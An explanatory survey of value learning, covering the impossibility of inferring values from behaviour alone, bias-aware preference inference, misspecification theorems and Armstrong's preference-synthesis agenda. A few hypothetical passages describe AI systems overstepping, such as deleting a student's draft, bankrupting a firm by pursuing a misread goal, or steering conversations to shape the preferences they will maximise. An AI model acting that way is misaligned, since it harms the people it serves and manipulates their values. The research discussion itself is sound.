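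The theorem depends on the choice of language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct planner and reward function, and every other pair takes pages to write. The theorem is false in that language, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable one. This gap in the mathematics offers little help to a value learner, because whoever designed the language would already have to know the person's values to give them the shortest code.

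Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as π itself. It seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to run π once for every available action to find the one that earns 1, but that planner can also run as fast as π if it can read the reward function's code, find π inside it and run that once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or the reward function alone, doesn't help either, because one half of each degenerate pair is trivial. Requiring the halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture in which the person is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

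Machine learning systems penalize complicated models using cruder measures than Kolmogorov complexity. In an introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Shah noted that the proof does not clearly extend to these measures, but he still took the proof as a sign that they would fail too.

### The part that is a conjecture

Occam's razor favours a degenerate pair over the correct one only if the correct one is also clearly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this informally. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being irrational. They admit that they can't define this formally, and a formal definition would come close to solving the problem.

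The main example is anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on a later judgement. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair of planner and reward function has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. From any pair, one can compute how much the person loses in each state by failing to act in their own interests. These losses form a huge, irregular table for a reasonable pair, but they are always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and one point at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

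Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that behaviour is complicated too, so they need to show that a reasonable pair contains information that π lacks. Their evidence is that people disagree about whether the same behaviour is rational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in Allais's lotteries were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People's judgements of their own values also shift with the order of the questions. Anyone who divides behaviour into values and mistakes therefore has to decide whose judgement to use and when to ask for it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make the division without finding one.

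This shows that a reasonable pair is complicated, but it is weaker evidence that the pair is more complicated than the simplest program for the person's behaviour. If the brain produces that behaviour by storing goals and planning imperfectly towards them, the shortest program for π might do the same. The reasonable pair would then be about as short as any, and the degenerate pairs, which contain a program for π plus a wrapper, could be slightly longer. The proof does not rule this out, but the brain would have to separate goals from planning fairly cleanly, and Christiano's picture of human decisions as a messy set of evolved processes makes that doubtful.

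A reader of Armstrong's essay thought that a little common sense would rule out the absurd explanations. That morning the reader had picked up a knife and made a sandwich. If people always did what they like least, the reader would have preferred to be stabbed, so a single observation rules out that explanation. Armstrong agreed that any particular explanation is easy to reject. But he worried that many less obvious ones would remain, also simpler than the correct one, and that excluding them all would amount to writing out the person's values by hand.

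The reader proposed more general tests, such as requiring that people's behaviour serve their values better than random actions would. Another participant raised the possibility that human activity is making a dystopia more likely than random actions would, through effects nobody yet understands. A learner applying the test would then have to conclude that people want the dystopia. Armstrong and the reader never agreed on how many such constraints would be enough, and neither had a working learner to try them on.

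### How people infer each other's goals

People guess each other's goals all the time and are often right. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People use these assumptions without noticing, which makes the task feel easier than it is. Similarly, most people have social skills, but nobody can write them down as a program.

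*Future directions for ambitious value learning*, an essay in the same sequence as Shah's definition, suggests building such assumptions into AI systems. One might be that regret is a bad sign, in which case the dieter's evening cake would count as a mistake. In the discussion, one participant proposed that people understand others by simulating them with their own, similar brains. This would explain why they have more trouble understanding people whose minds work very differently.

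Another participant doubted that people can tell a planner from its negation. Two business owners might behave identically even though one wants profit and pursues it competently, while the other wants losses and is so perfectly bad at getting them that the firm makes money. The participant could see no relevant difference between the two. The essay's author would reject the description of the second owner, on the strong prior assumption that people aim at what they want. The difference would matter in practice if a capable AI system took over the second owner's goal without the incompetence, because it would bankrupt the firm.

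How much a learner would need to be told is an open question. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, described an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". The learner could then begin to interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias as information about values. Without such examples, these texts would only be more behaviour to predict, and a learner that could predict every word of a paper on anchoring would still have no reason to accept the paper's claims about mistakes.

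In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste. A number seen beforehand changes what someone will pay for chocolate, much as a better flavour would. The brain also reuses its parts, so the moral preference for purity draws on the emotion of disgust. A learner might then sort the labelled examples correctly and go wrong on everything else. A more intelligent learner would do no better, because the examples would not determine where the boundary between preferences and biases lies.

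Sammy Martin, commenting on the essay, suggested using people's approval as a second source of data. People discount the future more steeply in what they do than in what they say they want, and racial bias also differs between actions and approval. Preferences should be the same in both, so any difference is probably bias. Martin expected this to reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs, but not to zero. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment is a reason for caution, because a gap between what people say and what they choose does not show which is mistaken.

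### Looking inside the head

The theorem covers only what a person does. Two people with the same policy could have different brains, so data from inside the brain might reveal differences in values that their behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this in an appendix, with an example about poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which fits either of two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and be going by the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens.

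Now suppose Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below 50%. Both call, but the code shows which version is playing to win. The candidate assumption is that an agent's preferences depend on the process that produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour. Armstrong later developed this idea into a proposal to look for preferences in people's mental models.

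Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if Alice were human, an observer who waited to see what she does when she knows Bob's cards would already be using normative assumptions about how people behave. Reading her brain would require assumptions as well. The poker programs are easy to interpret because their variables have names like "P_win", and the argument works only if the names mean what they seem to mean. Neurons have no names, so someone would have to decide which patterns of activity count as Alice's estimate of her chances and which count as her wanting something.

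Even a fully labelled program can leave it unclear what an agent values, as another of Armstrong's examples shows. The agent's entire program is to keep pressing a left-hand button, switch to a right-hand one if an outsider presses a third button, and switch back if the outsider presses again. The agent may value left-hand presses, in which case the outsider's button acts like coercive brain surgery. It may value right-hand presses, in which case the outsider frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or the outsider's button may change which of the two it enjoys. One reader answered that the question is a biological one, and that an observer should check whether the switch harms the agent's evolutionary fitness. That would settle the question only if an agent's values follow its fitness, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann reject for humans.

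Researchers who study goals in AI systems have the same disagreement, although they can inspect every number inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for a navigating agent's map and plans in its internal states, to judge the agent's behaviour against what it believes without assuming a particular reward structure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that both behavioural tests and internal probes assume that goals can be listed and specified in advance. On this view, finding a goal shows only that a formal model fits the system well. If that is right, brain data could narrow the range of explanations considerably and still leave the observer to choose a model of what a goal is.

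### Assumptions proposed since

Work from 2025 and 2026 tends to accept the result and argue about what to add. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite it as settled before discussing the dangers of optimising an imperfect description of human values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) treats the problem as a case of David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", as Armstrong and Mindermann had also done. Choosing one option over another may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence the AI system, and observing more choices of the same kind won't show which. *The Specification Trap* also objects to assuming a framework and then fitting it to data, because the framework carries its own normative commitments, including even the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function.

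de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more hopeful. People care about far more than they can ever show by acting, so a learner has to extend a small sample of their values to the rest. De Font-Reaulx argues that this is possible because values have a rational structure, which lets a learner infer some of them from others. If someone values their health, for instance, a learner could infer that they would value a medicine they have never heard of. This adds a useful constraint, since a random collection of rewards would have no such structure. But it assumes that people's values really do fit together in this way, and Sugden's work on context-dependent preferences gives some reason to doubt it.

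Assuming that people learn from experience also helps to a degree. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone whose choices come ever closer, on average, to the best available. An observer can then learn which action the person prefers in each state, but generally cannot tell how they rank the other actions. The stronger assumption of Boltzmann rationality bounds the error in the whole learned reward function, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each state. Both assumptions would rule out the anti-greedy explanation, but they would also rule out a dieter who keeps slipping most evenings.

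## Inferring values with a model of human bias

A learner can more easily make sense of a dieter who slips most evenings if it already has a model of how people give in to temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built such a learner in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They wrote programs that describe how someone with given preferences, beliefs and weaknesses would act, then inferred the preferences that best explain a person's actions. The impossibility proof does not rule this out, because the learner starts from a short list of planners that Evans and colleagues chose.

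### From actions back to preferences

The method has three steps:

1. Define a set of candidate people. Each candidate, θ, combines a utility for each outcome, beliefs about the world, a level of random error and a way of weighing the future.
2. For each candidate, calculate the probability of the actions that the observer saw.
3. Apply Bayes' rule, P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ). Here P(θ) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand, and candidates that predict the actions well gain on the others.

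Evans and colleagues started by treating all candidates within set limits as equally plausible. Some candidates discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If a step is a day and k is 1, a person who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). By the thirtieth day, they prefer the $100 instead.

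Suppose someone with k = 1 starts walking down a road. A doughnut worth 6 to them is three steps away, and a vegetarian meal worth 10 is two steps past the doughnut.

| Where the person is | Doughnut | Vegetarian meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 / (1 + 3) = 1.5 | 10 / (1 + 5) = 1.67 |
| At the doughnut shop | 6 / (1 + 0) = 6 | 10 / (1 + 2) = 3.33 |

At the start, the meal appeals to the person slightly more than the doughnut, so they phone the café to order it. When they reach the doughnut shop, the doughnut appeals to them much more, so they stop and eat one.

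A noisily rational model with no discounting explains this pair of actions poorly. It has to treat eating the doughnut as a mistake if the person values the meal more, or the phone call as a mistake if they value the doughnut more. The model fits best when the two are worth the same, which gives each action a probability of ½ and the pair ¼. An observer who missed the phone call would infer from this model that the person prefers doughnuts.

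The bias model fits better. With the values in the table and β = 1, the noisy-choice formula gives a probability of 0.54 for ordering the meal and 0.94 for eating the doughnut, or 0.51 for both, which is about twice the probability under the other model. If the two models were equally plausible at first, one such day makes the odds two to one in favour of the bias model, and ten such days make them more than a thousand to one.

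The actions also put limits on V, the value of the meal. Ordering it suggests that V/6 > 6/4, so V is more than 9. Stopping for the doughnut suggests that V/3 < 6, so V is less than 18. Random error makes both limits approximate. Still, the person probably values the meal more than the doughnut, but not enough to walk past the shop. A system that relied on this model would have the meal delivered.

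That response depends on Evans and colleagues' normative assumption that the discounting is a bias. The discounting could instead be part of what the person cares about, as with the Amsterdam employees' snacks.

### A comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested the learner on small maps with several places to eat. On one, Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café but ends up at a doughnut shop along the way, even though an identical shop is closer to where she started. A failure to foresee temptation explains this route, while a simple preference for doughnuts or for the café does not. On the same map, Beth takes a longer path to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, as someone who foresees the temptation might. An observer who isn't sure what Beth knows could also explain her path by supposing that she was heading for a noodle shop along it and didn't know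 it was closed.

In another example, one person took three walks. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and the third followed the long way round to the café. The learner assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as random error.

The walkers are fictional, so nobody could check these answers against their actual values. Evans and colleagues instead compared the answers with the judgements of people who saw the same maps. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is compatible with an even split and only weakly supports the learner's 59%. It still suggests that many people don't infer preferences simply by counting visits.

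In another test, 120 people knew that the walker was fully informed and had gone to the café twice before. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation of both Alice's and Beth's routes. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without that background and wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned a false belief or a simple taste, such as liking the second doughnut shop better. The learner ranked the same three explanations highest, which is fair evidence that it interprets behaviour much as people do. But if people share a mistaken theory of temptation, the learner will reproduce it, and Evans and colleagues called finding a better standard a priority.

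A person's bias can help an observer infer their values if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person with a dangerous hole between them and two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behavior doesn't reveal the preference, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like more. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result about learning how someone trades one kind of mistake against another in yes-or-no decisions. The trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are uncertain, even if the person decides imperfectly. For example, a doctor's decisions about borderline cases reveal more about how they weigh a missed illness against a needless treatment than their decisions to treat patients who are obviously ill.

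### Learning the bias along with the reward

Nobody has a full list of human biases, and a learner with the wrong list can badly misjudge what a person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. If the only bias the learner could model were hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A system that acted on this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

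Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could work out the biases from data instead. Their planner was a neural network that took in a map and a reward function and produced a policy. They adjusted both the network and the rewards until the policy matched a demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, one overestimated its chances and one underestimated them. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

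Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, but this isn't enough to distinguish someone who seeks a reward from someone who values the opposite and perversely acts against it. They therefore tried two additions. In one, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they assumed that demonstrators are close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it together with the rewards.

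The table shows how much of the available reward a system obtained, on average, when it planned perfectly with the rewards it had inferred.

| What the learner assumed about the demonstrator | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown bias, but many rewards known | 89.5% |
| Unknown bias, but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown bias, with neither addition | 2.6% |

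The learner with neither addition predicted behaviour best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. On new maps with the same rewards, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the learner that started close to optimal. The experiment clearly illustrates Christiano's argument that better prediction does not provide a mistake model.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their method because the network planned imprecisely. When they replaced it with an exact planning procedure and used the perfect planner as the demonstrator, the score was 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learning methods. They concluded that the loss from imprecise planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Over all twelve demonstrators, however, the exact procedure averaged 71.9%, well below both learning methods, and it scored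 under 9% with two of the noisy ones. A stronger network than those of 2019 would plan more precisely, but it would still need known rewards or near-optimal demonstrators.

### When the true explanation is missing

All these learners can choose only among the explanations they are given. If the true explanation is not among them, the model is misspecified. In a 2017 essay, Evans and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt simulated learners watching someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a learner that allowed only for rational behaviour plus noise was almost certain that the person didn't care about the task. When the person finished it on the ninth day, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the only remaining explanation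 was a great deal of noise. A learner that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became certain that the person didn't care.

A learner's mistakes about a person's situation can be as damaging as its mistakes about their psychology. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their password, a learner that assumes they remember it will infer that they like resetting it. When a pilot hits back by reflex after being attacked, the software that labels actions in video has to treat the blow either as a choice or as something that reveals no values, but the learner never observes the mental process that would show which is correct.

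Training a learner to predict more accurately can favour the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the person plans would bring it below 99%, and the learner would then select the model with the wrong values. The selected model would also predict that the person will keep doing the boring task after a shortcut to the goal appears.

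Steinhardt and Evans accept that the details of a person's behaviour could help reveal their goal, since people who study for an exam don't study like people who read for fun. As a warning, they cite language modelling, where models built around the trees linguists use to describe sentences predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a plain sequence.

Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or convinced that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a huge range of imaginable situations, so more situations of the same kind won't refute it. People doubt the theory because they know something about addiction, but Steinhardt and Evans saw no easy way to turn that knowledge into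 a formal assumption.

### How small an error is enough

These examples involve fairly large errors about people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which errors a learner can tolerate and still infer a reward function with the correct best policy. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can tolerate none. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong value of β, and can even be wrong about the pattern of people's mistakes, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. The dieter does not meet that condition. Neither learner can tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions affect the world.

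Researchers in this field usually assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where γ is the discount factor. Estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely, so a learner's γ will rarely be exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee a nearly correct result, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they are exact opposites. On this scale, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, however small the error in γ.

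The proof uses reward functions that differ by an immediate reward and a later penalty, much like a loan. Suppose a person values an apple at 1 and chocolate at 0, and the learner assumes that γ is 0.99. An alternative reward function gives chocolate a reward of 990 immediately and a penalty of 1,000 one step later.

- At γ = 0.99, the chocolate is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. The rival predicts the same behaviour as the true reward function, so the learner may settle on either.
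- At γ = 0.98, the chocolate is worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10. A system that planned with the rival reward function and this γ would serve chocolate.

A smaller error in γ doesn't remove the problem, because a larger loan has the same effect.

Tiny errors in recording behaviour can be just as serious. At β = 1, someone who values the apple 0.001 more than the chocolate picks it 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite taste picks it 49.975% of the time. A slight error in the recorded frequencies can therefore lead us to infer the opposite reward function. In this example the mistake would hardly matter to the person, who is almost indifferent. Skalse and Abate's scale ignores how much is at stake, which makes this theorem sound more alarming than it is.

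All these theorems concern what a learner can guarantee. They don't show that a typical learner will go this far wrong, and few people would propose a reward function with a hidden loan in it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the reward functions a learner may consider could avoid some of the negative results. For example, if only a single event carries reward, a wrong γ does no harm. But the restricted set must still include the true reward function, which is reasonable to assume for restaurants on a map but much harder to justify for everything a person cares about.

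### The right bias may not be enough

A learner could know exactly how someone is biased and still be unable to correct for it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits, worth 30, come one step after the exercise. Someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. After joining, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. A person who foresaw this would not have joined. Any form of discounting other than exponential can produce such reversals.

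A system might try to help by finding the rewards behind this behaviour and planning for them without the bias. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments, behaviour does not determine the rewards precisely enough to do this. Whatever the person's true reward function is, another one produces identical behaviour under their way of discounting but has a different best policy under ordinary exponential discounting.

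The gym shows how. Here are two people who discount in the same way and don't foresee their change of mind.

| | Benefits from exercise | Only likes joining |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward one step after exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, after joining | −1 | −1 |
| Total for joining and exercising, undiscounted | 13 | 0 |
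| Total for joining and going home, undiscounted | −1 | 1 |

Going home without joining is worth 0 to both. Both value their options the same way at each moment, so the noisy-choice formula gives them the same probabilities of joining and of exercising, whatever β is. Without the discounting, one of them should go to the gym and the other should stay home and enjoy having the membership card. An observer who knew their bias exactly and watched them forever couldn't tell which person was which. Evans and colleagues' learner had fewer possibilities to consider because it assigned utilities to a handful of restaurants.

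### Biased and learning people in recent models

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses more realistic psychology and, in some cases, data from real people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan with only part of the scene in mind. For example, a driver from southern California may overlook ice that a driver with long experience of North Dakota would watch for. The modeled driver chooses which objects to attend to by weighing their usefulness against mental effort, and the choice also depends on a habit of noticing or ignoring each kind of object. The driver then plans as if the other objects weren't there.

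Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers, with 125 drives each, and recovered their habits from the routes they took. A habit of ignoring traffic cones was easier to detect than a habit of ignoring parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a car was so large that drivers attended to cars anyway. The researchers also applied the method to AI drivers placed in real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. In both cases they gave the learner the drivers' reward function and used it to infer the bias, which is the reverse of value learning. The results show that a learner can recover biases of an assumed form when it is given what someone wants.

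*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues) drops the assumption that people already know what they like. In its example, a viewer tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers, while a recommendation system has a record of the choices but not of how much the viewer enjoyed them. The results are proofs, with no data from real or simulated viewers. The system can find the viewer's favourite just by predicting that they will repeat their last choice. It can also learn the values of the other options by counting how often the viewer picks each one, but only if the viewer chooses in the Boltzmann pattern. Early mistakes matter less as choices accumulate. The proofs require the viewer to outgrow their inexperience, so they don't cover someone like Bob the smoker, whose bias is permanent.

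A person's beliefs are also unknown. Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey covers methods for inferring both preferences and beliefs from what people do, many of which economists developed for real markets. In one study it describes, Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers, who faced one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Such models assume that buyers have no biases and maximise their expected reward given what they believe about the consequences. If a model gets those beliefs wrong, the error can distort its estimates of the buyers' preferences, as with the walker and the closed café.

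Inferring beliefs as well is difficult even when an agent is perfectly rational and its goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far but favour opposite treatments for the new patients, and an observer can't tell which model the AI relies on. The paper is about AI systems and uses no human data, but its argument should also apply to any person who acts on a model of the world. People's biases and unknown goals make the problem harder.

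The most direct test on people is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). It used recordings of 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people take all future rewards into account. Kim and colleagues instead assumed that people look a limited number of steps ahead, that this number changes with the situation, and that the rewards stay the same however far someone looks. For the road crossing, they trained separate policies that looked 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead, then trained another network to mix them according to the situation.

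On held-out episodes, the model correctly predicted 65% of actions in the road crossing, up from 55%, and 72% on the highway, up from 63%. Measures of how far ahead people looked also correlated with their self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness, which is some evidence that the model picked up a real difference between them. But the rewards it inferred were consistent with those from the standard method, so the better account of how people plan did little to change the estimate of what they wanted.

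## Armstrong's proposal to synthesise a person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts with how a person thinks, which every learner so far has had to infer from what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone does not reveal values, so the agenda needs a normative assumption. Armstrong's is that people's preferences are the judgements they make inside their own mental models, when they picture something and think "I want that" or "how embarrassing". In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he supported this assumption by arguing that when people know they are lying about what they want, it is generally because their words don't match what they privately think is better.

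The work has two parts. The first is to find these judgements and establish what they refer to, and the second is to combine them into a single utility function for one person at one time. Armstrong considers the first part more important because it defines what is being combined. People tend to have stronger opinions about the second, where they can see how the judgements might be combined and would prefer a different way.

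### Partial preferences

Armstrong proposes to synthesise a person's preferences from what he calls partial preferences. Each one compares two imagined situations along a single dimension and holds everything else fixed. Examples are "I wish I were rich" and "I don't want to go down that alley, in case I get mugged". Someone thinking about the alley has no opinion at that moment about most other things in the world.

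*Partial preferences and models*, one of many short posts Armstrong wrote in preparation, gives a formal version. Suppose someone is deciding whether to run home or walk. The foreground variables, y, are what the person is thinking about, such as how tired they are or whether a monster is behind them. The background variables, z, are everything else, including the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft. If y₁ stands for running and y₂ for walking, the person prefers running when

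y₁ + z is better than y₂ + z, for every z in the usual range,

where the plus sign means putting foreground and background together into a complete world. The usual range matters because the person would also run if Voyager 2 were about to hit them on the head. Armstrong later replaced this definition. As he explained in *Toy model piece 1*, it fixes two values of y, so it can't express a thought like "the more people smile, the better the world is".

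*Simple and composite partial preferences* describes a case in which the Notre-Dame fire threatens a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Ten firefighters could go in and save it, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Most people would have to reason their way to an answer about whether they should, drawing on several partial preferences. Armstrong separates such answers from those that come directly from one mental model.

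Partial preferences can also rest on false beliefs. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected. If that expectation is false, Armstrong's system would keep their preferences for happiness and respect but steer them away from the date. It would handle Harsanyi's pneumonia patient, who asked for the wrong medicine, in the same way.

### What the symbols refer to

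"I wish I were rich" exists in the brain as a pattern of activity, and a learner has to establish that part of the pattern means "rich". Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposes to solve it by testing predictions. If a certain pattern means "rabbit", it should help to predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to talk about rabbits. If a supposed hunger signal appears only when the person is having sex, the interpretation is wrong, and the signal probably has to do with sex. A learner could pass this test by picking a complicated mixture of brain signals that happened to match the data, so Armstrong would also restrict which signals it may pick.

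The test works best in ordinary life, where a concept comes with other concepts that usually go with it, which Armstrong calls a web of connotations. People who want "natural" products, for example, tend to assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. If technology makes "natural" hard to apply, a system could use those three concepts instead, since they still make sense in strange environments.

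Charlie Steiner doubted that prediction leads to the right concepts. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner argued that human values appear only at a middle level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and that a system judged on prediction alone will move to a more detailed level and use different concepts from people. In the discussion, Steiner gave the example of someone who wants to stay healthy. Today it makes no difference whether a system understands this as "healthy" or as a list of what each organ should be doing. With better technology, the person might be happy to become a cyborg, and a system working from the list would try to prevent it.

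One reader replied that human brains also encode the world in different ways, yet travellers who make an honest effort learn the values of foreigners reasonably well. Steiner answered that people who agree about all the everyday cases can still disagree widely about trolley problems and visions of utopia. Such disagreement is acceptable for a narrow learner but not for an ambitious one, because a system that can rebuild human bodies will soon face cases far from everyday life.

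Another reader noticed that the AI system has internal symbols of its own, which someone would also have to connect to the world. This raises the question of why the partial preferences are needed, since once both sets of symbols were grounded, someone could just tell the system to find out what "human values" means to people. One answer is that people are much less clear about "human values" than about the alley, so grounding the phrase would give the system an accurate account of their confusion.

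### Questions the person has not considered

People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. A person explaining an idea isn't thinking about their taste in music, but could answer a question about it straight away. Armstrong credits Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, with a similar point about translators. They can't list everything they know, and need to see the words to recall it.

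Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals to reach these preferences. *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines a hypothetical as a short event, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that would make the person imagine a situation and judge it, whether or not they say anything. Each hypothetical is supposed to be the first in some period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones haven't influenced the answer. There are far too many hypotheticals to put to anyone, so the system would estimate the person's reaction to each.

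The questions can be strange, such as Armstrong's example of whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. But they have to be short, because a long conversation can create new preferences, and a system that will later maximise the result has an incentive to steer the conversation. Armstrong wants to know what the person would think on first meeting a new problem, whereas other proposals use what the person would think if they were wiser.

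A reader named Avturchin asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make them up. Armstrong said it was a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict each other more than answers to familiar questions do, but in patterns that carry information.

Armstrong's *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) shows what the patterns might look like. A person considers how much they would pay for a small violin, and their invented answers average about 5.5. The answers differ between morning, midday and evening, and also change when the description accurately mentions that the violin is handmade. The system could take the plain average, or give more weight to the evening answers because there are fewer of them. It could also decide that the person's evening self represents them best, or that "handmade" has only a passing appeal. Armstrong would consult the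 person's own views about such things, where they have any.

Armstrong thought that, in practice, a system could ask one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and spoiled the remaining data. The commenter tailcalled wondered whether later answers should be preferred instead, since opinions usually improve when people think for longer. Kleinberg et al. also trusted the more deliberate answer. Armstrong's preference for first reactions protects the person from manipulation, but it also means taking a hasty answer as a good guide to someone's values, even though the dieter's first reaction to cake is to eat it.

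### Combining the pieces

The next step is to group similar partial preferences and generalise them. For example, the method would group a wish to go to the cinema with a friend today with other preferences about films and company, then generalise them into a rule that covers every film, companion and circumstance. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft. Armstrong thought standard machine learning should be able to do this.

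One reader couldn't see how this would work for the value they placed on positive conscious experiences, because they had no way of telling whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having one. That looks like a very hard philosophical problem, and no algorithm for grouping data will solve it. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged to symbol grounding, and agreed that machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all". His reply moves the problem to an earlier step but doesn't make it easier. Grounding by prediction works for rabbits because someone can check whether a rabbit is there, but nobody knows how to make the same check for experiences in an unfamiliar kind of mind.

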